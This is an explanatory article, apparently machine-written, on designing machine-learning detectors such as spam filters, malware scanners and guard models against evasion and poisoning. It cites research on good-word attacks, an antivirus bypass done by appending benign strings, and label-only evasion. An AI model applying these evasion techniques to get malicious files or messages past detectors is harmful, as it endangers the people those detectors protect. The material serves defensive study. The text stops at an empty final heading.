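# Designing and testing machine-learning detectors that attackers try to evade

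## Why a classifier behaves differently when someone gains from its errors

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, usually after a learning algorithm has fitted it to examples whose category people already know. A detector is a classifier that an organisation deploys to tell malicious inputs from benign ones. Examples include malware scanners, spam filters, fraud filters and deepfake detectors. Guard models, a newer kind, screen what goes into or comes out of a language model. Someone gains when a detector is wrong, and therefore has a reason to change the inputs in response to it. A program that names bird species from photographs does not face this problem.

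Most detectors compute a score that rises with the evidence of malice, then flag every input whose score is at or above a chosen threshold. The system then blocks a flagged input, quarantines it or sends it to an analyst. A false positive is a benign input that the detector flags, and a miss is a malicious input that it passes. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of malicious inputs that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so an operator who wants fewer false positives from the same detector has to accept more misses.

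### Rare attacks and the cost of false alarms

A hypothetical scanner checks 1,000,000 email attachments a day, of which 100 are malicious. The base rate, the share of all inputs that are malicious, is therefore 0.01%. The scanner has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 90 of the malicious attachments and about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign ones. The security team receives about 1,090 alarms a day, of which 90 are real. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are malicious, is about 8%, even though the detection and false-positive rates sound very good.

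The general formula is a case of Bayes' theorem. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate:

precision = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When *b* is tiny, the formula multiplies the detection rate by a number close to zero and the false-positive rate by a number close to one, so better detection barely improves precision. A scanner that caught all 100 malicious attachments at the same false-positive rate would still have a precision of only 9%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the operator raises the threshold until the false-positive rate is 0.01% and the detection rate falls to 80%, there are 80 true alarms and about 100 false ones, and precision is about 44%. However, ten more malicious attachments are delivered each day. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attachment does to the organisation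 and how much its analysts' time costs.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this reasoning to systems that look for break-ins in the logs of a computer network. Its example is a small site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Even if the system caught every intrusion, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At the same false-positive rate but a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% of alarms would be true. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the mail scanner's first setting, about 2% of alarms would be true even if every intrusion were caught. The fallacy is to ignore the base rate in such judgements. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that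 one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson also claimed that people who receive mostly false alarms learn to ignore all of them. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so Axelsson relied on indirect evidence from research on operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. By that standard the mail scanner fails even at its stricter setting, where 56% of alarms are false. Attackers can also exploit this habit. Axelsson cited advice from 1948 that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms and respond more slowly.

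*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) lists the base-rate fallacy among ten pitfalls in security research. In *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*, Biggio (2024) wrote that where attacks are very rare, even extremely low false-positive rates are typically unacceptable.

Plain accuracy, the share of all inputs that a classifier gets right, hides the problem. A program that passed every attachment would be right 99.99% of the time and catch nothing. The scanner at its first setting makes about 1,010 errors a day, so its accuracy is 99.90%, lower than that of the program that passes everything. The same thing happens with real data. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used 3.5 million network connections, of which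 97.47% were benign, so always answering "benign" gives an accuracy of 97.47%. Of the three models they trained for comparison, the only neural network ended up answering "benign" every time.

### The assumption that an opponent breaks

The two error rates, which the arithmetic above treats as fixed properties of the detector, are measurements from a test. The builder collects labelled examples, trains the detector on some of them and counts its errors on the rest. These counts are a good forecast of how the detector will do in use if the inputs it meets there resemble the collected examples. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, call this assumption stationarity, meaning that future data come from the same distribution as the training data. Training depends on this assumption as much as testing does, because a learning algorithm picks the function that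 makes the fewest or least serious errors on past examples, which is sensible only if future examples resemble them.

Stationarity often fails even when nobody is trying to evade the classifier. Biggio notes that operating systems receive updates and software libraries drop old functions, so ordinary programs come to look different from those collected a year earlier. Such change is called drift, and some learning methods cope with it by adapting as the data change.

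*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes the changes attackers cause from drift. Methods built for drift let the data change over time but assume the change doesn't depend on the classifier, whereas an attacker's changes do. A 10% miss rate on a test collection is an average over many files, most of them written by people who had never encountered this scanner. Once an attacker finds a variant that the scanner passes, they have every reason to send it repeatedly and no reason to send the ones it catches. Missed files, which were rare in the test, can then become most of what arrives.

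Dalvi and colleagues modelled the situation as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own gains and losses. The adversary loses something with every change to a message, so it makes the changes only if getting the message through is worth more than the total loss. A spammer also gains nothing from an email changed so much that it no longer sells the product. Their experiments used a naive Bayes filter, the standard method for spam at the time. It weights each word by how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights and compares the sum with a threshold.

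The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages the list had received. On the original messages, the filter missed 94 spam messages and wrongly flagged 2 legitimate ones. When a simulated spammer who knew the filter's weights could add up to 20 words to each spam message, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, it missed 408.

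The filter still flagged only 2 legitimate messages after the spammer added words, because neither the filter nor the legitimate mail had changed. Anyone monitoring complaints about lost email would have seen nothing wrong. The mail scanner is more vulnerable to this problem because most of its alarms are false. If attackers find a disguise that halves its detection rate from 90% to 45%, daily alarms fall from about 1,090 to about 1,045. Ordinary daily variation could easily hide that drop, while 55 malicious attachments a day reach their targets instead of 10.

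Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter designed to account for the spammer's tactics. For each message, it estimates the chance that the text is another message disguised in the way that best suits a spammer. When the spammer added words, this filter missed 93 pieces of spam and flagged no legitimate mail, slightly better than the ordinary filter did with no opponent. When the spammer used synonyms, it missed 164. These are large improvements, but the test favors the defender, because the filter is given the spammer's costs and strategy while the spammer assumes the filter is still the ordinary one. When the researchers ran the game for many rounds, with the spammer studying the filter's latest verdicts each time, the two sides never settled, and the filter's performance swung between two levels. Words the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped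 them, and they then became signs of honest mail again.

### Evasion and poisoning

The spammer in that experiment attacked a finished filter, but an attacker can also interfere with a detector while it is learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks partly by when they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious input so that the deployed detector passes it. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker corrupts the data from which the detector learns. NIST also counts tampering with a model's parameters or code as poisoning, but the data are the exposed part of a detector that learns from incoming mail or from files that strangers submit.

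Evasion outside the laboratory is common and often crude. Vassilev and colleagues report that the American identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, held up pictures or videos of somebody else, or used deepfakes to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Researchers examined 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that someone had altered to deceive it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the mathematical optimisation that dominates the research literature. This matters for a defender's priorities, but the sample is biased because it includes only pages the detector was already unsure about, and would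 therefore miss a highly skilful evasion.

An attacker may poison a detector's training data either to get particular malicious inputs through later or to make the detector so unreliable that its owners give up on it. An early attack on spam filters, from 2008, had the second aim. The attacker sends spam containing many words from ordinary correspondence, the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam, and it starts to flag legitimate mail. This kind of attack is powerful when malicious messages are rare. If poisoning raised the mail scanner's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%, the team would face about 10,000 false alarms a day, precision would fall below 1%, and the team might reasonably consider switching the scanner off. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues had already asked whether an adversary could degrade a detector until its administrators felt forced to disable it.

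An attacker can poison a detector without breaking into anything, because anyone can submit files to the shared platforms where security companies exchange samples. Antivirus signatures or some other outside process then label the files, so the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. This makes poisoning harder but still possible. Frequent retraining gives the attacker more opportunities. Barreno and colleagues observed that a system that learns continuously copes better with a changing world but also gives an adversary the chance to steer it, perhaps so gradually that nobody notices.

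### From spam filters to guard models

The field took shape around these two ideas within a few years. In 2004, the year of Dalvi and colleagues' paper, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek also showed that small changes to a message could defeat simple spam filters. The first known poisoning attack followed in 2006, against a program that wrote signatures for computer worms. In the same year, Barreno and colleagues published their question about machine learning, and answered it mostly by sorting attacks into types. They distinguished attacks by whether the attacker influences training or only probes the finished system, whether the target is one particular input or any input, and whether the result is only misses or so many misses and false alarms that the system becomes useless. Following a rule from the rest of computer security, they also assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm.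 They called their own proposals for defences speculative.

In 2013 two research groups independently found that an attacker with full access to a model could use optimisation to compute changes to an input that would fool it, and that deep neural networks for recognising images were as easy to fool as spam filters had been. Research on evasion grew quickly after that. Many published defences did well in their inventors' tests but failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence. Vassilev and colleagues partly blame a lack of theory. Much of modern cryptography has proofs of security under stated conditions, while defences for learning systems mostly rest on the observation that they seem to work.

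In 2026 NIST announced a theorem by Vassilev that applies to guard models. It builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 work on the limits of formal systems and proves that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The theorem does not show how to find a prompt that succeeds, and Vassilev holds that defenders can still harden a system until it is no longer easy to exploit.

That leaves the builder of a detector with two things to work on, the price of getting past it and the speed of repair afterwards. Five principles guide the work:

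1. Combine independent signals, so that the detector does not depend on a single kind of evidence.
2. Report calibrated scores, so that of all the inputs with a score of 0.8, about 80% prove to be malicious.
3. Assume that the attacker knows the model.
4. Measure robustness against named attacks, and state the result for each one.
5. Keep retraining the detector on new examples for as long as it is in use.

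## Stating what the attacker knows and can do

A claim that a detector resists evasion means little unless it specifies the attacker. A scanner that stops an attacker who relies on guesswork may fail against one who has a copy of the software. A threat model is a written statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, abilities and budget, and it should be specific enough that two testers using it would run comparable tests.

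Most research describes the attacker by goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy, the four headings listed in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). The template below splits capabilities into permitted changes and query access, and adds lines for budget and success. It leaves strategy open because a builder who fixes the attacker's method in advance learns only how well the detector does against that method. The right-hand column fills in the template for the hypothetical mail scanner.

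| Line | What it settles | Entry for the mail scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the attacker wants | Deliver a working malicious attachment to at least one employee's inbox |
| Knowledge | Which parts of the system the attacker knows | All of them: the code that unpacks files, the features, the parameters and the threshold |
| Permitted changes | What the attacker can alter | Anything in the file, but not the mail server or the training data |
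| Query access | How many inputs the attacker can submit, and what comes back | Unlimited on a private copy, with scores; 100 messages a day on the live scanner, with only the verdict |
| Budget | Time, skill and money | One skilled person for two weeks, and $1,000 of rented computing |
| Success | What counts as a win | The scanner passes the file, and the file still does its damage when a tester opens it on an isolated machine |

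Both halves of the success line are necessary because breaking a malicious file is an easy way to get it past a scanner, and counting broken files as successes makes the scanner look worse than it is. The entry for permitted changes excludes poisoning, which needs its own threat model.

The knowledge line should cover the whole system. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows everything about a model but nothing about how its input is prepared has only limited knowledge of the system. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues likewise object that researchers often study models in isolation, when in practice models are parts of larger pipelines.

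The attacker's budget is the hardest item to specify. Researchers often count queries, meaning inputs that the attacker submits to see the response, but query counts can misrepresent the effort involved. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors while keeping them visually the same for visitors. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. By that measure, the winners' attack took the least effort. However, the winners were two professional researchers who finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, while the person who came third finished in 12 days. The winners spent some of their time waiting to see how their rivals did, so the dates exaggerate the difference in effort. The team that used 9,982 queries had probably automated the work and spent little human time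 on it.

Another approach is to assign a cost to each change. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) does this for edits to a phishing site's features and defines the minimal evasion cost as the smallest total that gets a correctly detected site past the classifier. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso argue that for fraud the threat model should also include the attacker's gain, because some successful frauds are worth more than others. For example, $1,000 is more than an attacker would spend to steal one gift card, but far less than they might spend to empty a company's bank account.

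### Levels of access

With white-box access, the attacker sees the whole model, including its learned parameters. If the model is a neural network, the attacker can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would change the score, and then make the changes that lower it most.

With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the response. If the response includes a score, the attacker can keep each change that lowers it, even while the detector still flags the input. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) assumes such an attacker against phishing-page detectors and uses a search method that needs no gradients.

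With label-only access, the attacker sees only the verdict. A change that lowers the score but leaves it above the threshold then looks the same as one that doesn't lower it at all. This makes the search harder, but it can still succeed. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) evaded Android malware detectors in 78.8% of attempts on average with labels alone.

Researchers use these names inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences and found that one definition of "white-box" included the training data while another excluded it, and that one paper's "gray-box" attacker matched another's "white-box" attacker. They recommend dropping the box terms and stating, for each component, what the attacker knows and whether the attacker can read it, change it or only query it. A builder who keeps the terms can avoid most of the confusion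 by completing the knowledge and query lines.

### Why assume that the attacker has the model

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Barreno and colleagues borrowed this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, when they assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) goes further and assumes that the attacker also knows the training data, the features and the parameters.

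The principle fits detectors imperfectly because a detector has nothing quite like a key. A key is short and random, and its owner can replace it quickly. A model's parameters are learned from data, and the attacker may be able to collect much of that data. If the parameters leak, a model retrained on the same data is likely to share many of the old one's weaknesses. Secrecy is therefore a less reliable defense for a detector than for a cipher.

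Attackers can also obtain a model or details of how it works. Antivirus companies install their models on customers' computers, where anyone can reverse-engineer them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes how researchers extracted a list that the antivirus product Cylance used to avoid false alarms, and found that malicious files containing strings from that list passed as benign. It also describes a facial recognition company that exposed its code and training data through a badly configured web service. Sometimes the owner publishes the model. Google published the file-type classifier that helped to scan Gmail attachments, which gave Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues white-box access to a production system for *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025).

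An attacker who can't get the model can train a substitute. The email security company Proofpoint used to include its spam scores in message headers. According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, anyone who collected those scores could build a copycat classifier and use what they learned from it to write emails that would score well. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) added that customers commonly ran the scoring engine together with a second scoring service, so a message that evaded the engine would not necessarily evade the whole product.

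The substitute doesn't have to match the target exactly, because an input that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task. Researchers call this transfer, but it is far from reliable. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full access.

White-box tests are also useful when real attackers can't get white-box access. If the mail scanner survives a label-only attack, the model may be robust or the attacker may have searched badly, and the result doesn't show which. For this reason, McFadden and colleagues use white-box attacks to measure the benefit of hardened training. A test that withholds the model partly measures how well the model was kept secret, and its result no longer holds once the model leaks.

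### From a changed vector to a working file

An attacker who knows everything about the model still doesn't fully control its input. Most malware detectors work on a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes the file, rather than on the file itself. DREBIN, a widely studied Android detector, uses ones and zeros to record whether an app contains each of a large number of permissions, web addresses and code components. If *z* is the app and *x* = φ(*z*) is its vector, an attacker who knows the model can calculate a change δ such that the model labels *x* + δ benign. But the attacker has to send the victim an app, not a vector, and there may be no working app whose vector is *x* + δ.

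Turning a one into a zero means removing something the malware may need. Malware that makes money by sending premium-rate text messages, for example, must keep the permission to send them. Turning a zero into a one is usually possible but can change other features too, because a new function call needs valid parameters and may need supporting code. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features and write them as η, so the modified app has the vector *x* + δ + η. The attacker generally can't calculate η in advance, and it may raise or lower the score.

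They define four constraints that a realistic attack has to satisfy:

1. Available transformations are the changes the attacker can make to the real object. Many malware studies allow only additions, since removing code could break the program.
2. Preserved semantics means that the object still does what the attacker needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so testers check this by running a fixed set of tests on both.
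3. Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
4. Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives whatever the system does before the model sees the input, such as compressing an image or stripping unused code from a program.

For the mail scanner, the table's lines on permitted changes and success already cover the first two constraints. Plausibility matters mainly to the recipient, who has to believe that the attachment is an invoice before opening it. The last constraint depends on the company's own system. If the mail gateway strips hidden content from documents before scanning them, an attack that relies on hidden harmless text fails regardless of the model. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier Android attack on similar grounds, because it declared permissions that the app never used, which a simple check could remove.

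None of the four constraints limits how much of the file the attacker can change. Research on images usually sets such a limit because an altered photograph has to look the same as the original, but nobody compares a malicious program with an earlier version of itself. A builder who copies this limit may rule out the attacks that matter.

Attacks on vectors alone are still useful to a defender. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a working evasive program can exist only if some change to the vector evades the detector while respecting the limits real programs place on features. A builder who can prove that no such change exists doesn't need to construct programs. A failed search is weaker evidence, because a better search might succeed. If the search succeeds, the builder still doesn't know whether a real program can have that vector. For this reason, *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden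 and Cavallaro, 2026) treats such attacks as only a theoretical upper bound on the threat.

The constraints make evasion harder but not rare. In experiments on 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues added code from benign apps to malicious ones without removing any of the original code. The modified apps evaded both DREBIN and a version of it hardened against such attacks, and each took only a few minutes on average to produce.

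### Do real attackers work this way?

Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom work in industry, argue that attackers rarely need anything this elaborate. They searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They also ran the study of phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues described. The most common tricks in their 100 altered pages were of kinds phishers have used for decades: changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20).

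Their explanation is that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, which is seldom calculating a clever change to the input. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of such an attack is building the tool, not doing the optimisation; the tool has to produce many different attacks with no obvious common mark for defenders to find. Of the 88 papers they reviewed, 63% ran their experiments on images and 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same objection for network intrusion detection, where outsiders can't normally query the detector and the simplest attacks are blind changes that require no knowledge of it.

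If this is right, a company that prepares for white-box attacks may waste its money. Raff and colleagues express this as a formula. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *p* the share of all inputs that are adversarial attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by using a robust model. They assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model. If all errors are equally harmful and training the robust model costs nothing extra, it is worth using only when *z* is smaller than *A* × *p*. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be more than 94.05% accurate.

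For the mail scanner, *p* is at most 0.01%, so a robust replacement could make no more than about 100 extra errors a day. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the limit rises to about 9,900. But almost all of those errors would be false alarms, and the formula leaves out the harm done if analysts stop reading the alarms. It also treats *p* as fixed, although attackers send more of whatever works.

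The evidence about real attackers is also incomplete. A phishing page built with gradients might look no different from one built by guessing, and a successful attack may never appear in an incident report. In slides for a 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Much of the disagreement disappears once a builder separates a worst-case bound from a forecast. A white-box test measures how badly the detector could do against someone who knew everything about it. The damage it finds is only a minimum, since a better attack might do more. A forecast estimates which attacks will arrive next month and how many of each. A detector can fail a white-box test completely and still stop nearly all the attacks that people actually send.

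The forecast should guide most routine spending. A forecast for the mail scanner might describe a criminal who doesn't know which scanner the company uses, disguises known malware with an off-the-shelf packing tool, and moves on to another company after a few days. If most of the 100 malicious attachments come from such criminals, the next month's money should be spent on handling packed files and speeding up analysis. Robust training would do little to stop this criminal, and Raff and colleagues note that it can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

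The worst case should guide decisions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing a model or installing it on customers' machines. It should also determine how much the rest of the system relies on the detector. If a white-box attack succeeds 95% of the time, the company can act on that result without spending anything on robust training, by keeping its other protections instead of assuming the scanner will catch everything. Where an attacker has a lot to gain, the forecast also moves closer to the worst case. Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for some governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build on. They also expect that as companies improve their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. Automation could make that happen sooner, because people can use a tool like the one Pierazzi and colleagues tested without the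 expertise needed to build it.

### What secrecy still buys

Defenders have reason to keep a model secret even if their tests assume the attacker knows it. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because most real attackers have limited knowledge. Four such defences are common.

A limit on queries is most effective against automated searches. A limit of 1,000 would have stopped the contest team that used 9,982 queries, but none of the three teams that finished ahead of it. The mail scanner's threat model allows 100 live messages a day, or 1,400 in two weeks. That is more than twice what the third-placed contestant needed, although the contestants could see scores. Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts, so a limit depends on whether the operator can recognise that the accounts belong together. If the scanner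 is a commercial product, an attacker may be able to buy a copy and query it without limit.

Hiding the scores has almost no downside, and the Proofpoint case shows why it is worth doing. It slows both the search for an evasive input and the training of a substitute model, but it can't prevent either, because attacks that use only the labels have succeeded.

Attackers learn less from each query when the detector delays its verdict or makes it less clear. Facebook's anti-spam system, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, checks for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and only then examines the content. A spammer who gets blocked usually can't tell which check was responsible. The system may also respond differently to the same post on different occasions, by removing it, banning the user, asking for proof that the user is human, or waiting.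 Withholding information also affects ordinary users. If the mail scanner quarantined attachments without telling the sender, attackers would learn less, but the senders of about 1,000 legitimate attachments a day wouldn't know that theirs had been held.

Randomisation makes the verdict itself unpredictable. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) replaced a single classifier with ten, each trained on its own selection of features with some random noise added. For each input, the system picks about a third of the ten at random and combines their outputs. The attacker in their test saw only labels but could make unlimited queries. Attacks always succeeded against the original classifier but only 32.49% of the time against the ensemble, and accuracy on ordinary inputs rose from 94.2% to 96.5%. The attacker needed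 more queries against the ensemble in 78.08% of cases, but in about 20% the ensemble was no better than the original or slightly worse.

Random selection accounts for only a small part of the fall in the success rate. When the researchers switched off only the random selection, attacks succeeded 35.63% of the time. Random selection had more effect on how often the attacker needed extra queries, which was only 65.50% of cases without it. All these figures come from 600 artificial data points with ten features each, split evenly between two classes, and from one attack method. That method finds the boundary between the detector's two verdicts by repeatedly halving the distance to it, which works well only if the detector gives the same answer each time it receives the same query. An attacker who knew about the random selection could send each query several times and take the majority answer,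 but Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues did not test this.

Randomisation has a further weakness in email, where an attacker can send the same file to many people. Suppose a disguised attachment gets past the scanner on 30% of random draws. If the attacker sends it to ten employees and the scanner makes a fresh draw for each message, the chance that at least one copy arrives is about 97%. Reusing one draw for every copy of a file would lower the chance to 30%, but the attacker could get a new draw by changing a single byte. The draw is the closest thing a detector has to the secret key in Kerckhoffs's principle, so a fair test of such a system would give the attacker all ten classifiers and withhold only the draw.

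## Choosing signals that are costly to fake

Query limits and hidden scores slow an attacker's search, but what the search can find depends on the detector's signals, the properties of an input that it uses as evidence. Some signals take no effort to change, and spammers were exploiting this more than twenty years ago.

### The good-word attack

In a good-word attack, a spammer adds words that are common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. Dalvi and colleagues had simulated a spammer who knew the filter's weights. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how well a spammer could evade a filter without knowing its weights. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but logistic regression chooses them to separate spam from legitimate mail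 as well as possible. Lowd and Meek then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

Adding random dictionary words to spam backfired because so much spam already contained them. Words that were frequent in news articles or online discussions but infrequent in spam worked much better. With the best word lists, 112 words were enough to get spam past naive Bayes and 149 to get it past logistic regression, and the spammer needed no access to either filter. A spammer who could send test messages needed fewer words. Against logistic regression, about 4,300 queries reduced the number to 20, and about 69,000 reduced it to nine.

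Logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in the ordinary test, but it was easier to fool with test messages because it put very large weights on some words. A builder who compared the filters only on ordinary mail would therefore have chosen the more fragile one. Frequent retraining was the only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found.

The attack on the antivirus product Cylance that Raff and colleagues described exploited the same weakness by appending strings from a computer game to malicious files. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), it worked on about 85% of the files that outside researchers tried, and on 50% in the company's own tests. SC Media reported that the strings raised the score of a version of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, from −852 to +999 on a scale from −1,000 (most malicious)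 to +1,000 (most benign).

### The cost-to-fake test

Good words are poor evidence because a spammer can easily add them and the message still sells its product. A signal is costly to fake if changing it is hard or breaks the attack, and a builder can check any candidate signal for both. Ransomware has to read and write most of its victim's files, so an attacker can't remove that behaviour without losing the ransom. The name of the ransomware file is a poor signal because the attacker can change it to anything.

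The table applies the test to five possible signals for the mail scanner, with invented costs.

| Signal | Cost of changing it | Does the attack still work? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash, a fingerprint of the exact file | Seconds, to alter one byte | Yes | Use only to block known files |
| Wording of a fake invoice | Minutes, to rewrite it | Yes | Treat as weak evidence |
| Share of the file that is readable text | Seconds, to append more text | Yes | Leave out |
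| Code that starts another program when someone opens the document | Days, to find another way of running the malware | Only if the attacker finds one | Keep |
| Packing, which hides a program's code | Little effort, but unpacked malware is easier to recognise | Yes, with a higher risk of detection | Keep |

Signals that are easy to fake are still useful. A file hash catches every attacker who doesn't change the file, and it almost never causes a false alarm. But the builder should expect it to stop working as soon as an attacker changes the file.

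The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research organisation at MITRE, ranks signals on a five-level scale by how hard they are to avoid. Its worked example is a rule for catching AdFind, a tool that can list the accounts and computers on a Windows network. The rule flagged activity only when the file was named adfind.exe and certain command-line options were used. Changing the options would mean editing the tool's source code, but an attacker could escape the rule just by renaming the file. A rule that requires every condition to hold is only as robust as its weakest condition. The center replaced the file name with the original name stored inside the program, which an attacker can change only by recompiling the tool or editing its bytes, and this moved the rule from the first level to the second. The center's *Observables Quick Search* puts the registry entries that Windows keeps for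 scheduled tasks at the fifth level. These entries appear whichever tool the attacker uses to schedule a task.

How hard a signal is to fake can also change after the builder has estimated it. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) assumed that malware authors could not get their programs signed by a trusted publisher. Microsoft has since described attackers who impersonated registered businesses and tricked certificate authorities into issuing trusted signing certificates. The paper's list of trusted publishers included only well-known signers with no malware in the training data, and these attackers didn't necessarily obtain a signature from any of them. A detector that trusted any valid signature would have been much more exposed.

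### Why a maximum survives what a sum does not

Attackers can usually add a feature more easily than they can remove one the malware needs, such as an imported library function. An additive attack, such as the good-word attack, only adds material. Such attacks work against any detector that lets benign evidence cancel malicious evidence.

Suppose the mail scanner gives an attachment +3 for one malicious feature and −1 for each benign feature, and flags totals of 0 or more. An attacker who adds four benign features brings the total to −1, and the attachment gets through with the malicious feature still in it. If the scanner used the highest single value instead of the total, the score would stay at +3 however many benign features the attacker added.

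Taking the maximum can cause false alarms that summing avoids. A legitimate attachment, such as an accountant's spreadsheet that starts another program, might have the same +3 feature along with ten benign ones. Its total is −7, so the summing scanner passes it, but the scanner that takes the maximum scores it +3 and flags it.

The maximum is one example of a monotone function, a function that never falls when any of its inputs rises. If *x* is the feature vector of a malicious file, *x*′ is the vector after the attacker's additions, *f* is the score and *t* is the threshold, the argument takes one line:

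*x* ≤ *x*′, so *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′), and if *f*(*x*) ≥ *t* then *f*(*x*′) ≥ *t*.

If the detector flags a file before the additions, it will therefore still flag the file after them, no matter how much the attacker adds, how many queries they make or whether they have the model's parameters.

The first step of the argument, *x* ≤ *x*′, requires that the attacker's additions never lower a feature's value. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) points out that proportions and histograms don't meet this requirement. An attacker who can't delete a file's readable strings can still reduce the share of any one character by appending text made of other characters.

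Gimenez and colleagues ran eight automated attacks, each for up to a minute, on 200 malicious Windows files that the detector had caught. With a standard set of several thousand features, including histograms, a monotone neural network withstood every attack on only 71.5% of the files, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. With 40 features chosen because they are hard to reduce, the monotone network was never evaded. However, it separated malware from ordinary programs poorly, scoring 69.0% on a measure where guessing gets 50% and perfect separation gets 100%. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 94.6% with the same 40 features and withstood the attacks on 98.5% of files. Gimenez and colleagues consider that the best trade-off, although the random forest was tested against only these eight attacks and lacks the monotone network's proof, which covers all additions.

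A builder can often turn an unsuitable feature into one that only rises. Incer and colleagues did this in several ways:

- An attacker can easily switch from one packing tool to another, so they replaced the separate features for each tool with a single one for any packer.
- An attacker can also load a library while the program runs instead of declaring it in advance, so they merged the two kinds of import.
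- They reversed the signature feature, which became 1 when a trusted publisher had not signed the program. Removing a signature then raises the feature.

They dropped network addresses and most of the information in file headers, which attackers can change in either direction.

Gimenez and colleagues also argue that every detector robust to a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotone model on suitably transformed features. For example, if no addition can turn a "malicious" verdict into "benign", then the verdict, coded as 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, never falls when something is added, so it is already monotone. A builder who wants complete protection from additive attacks therefore needs a monotone detector, but can choose how to make it monotone.

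### What the guarantee cost in earlier detectors

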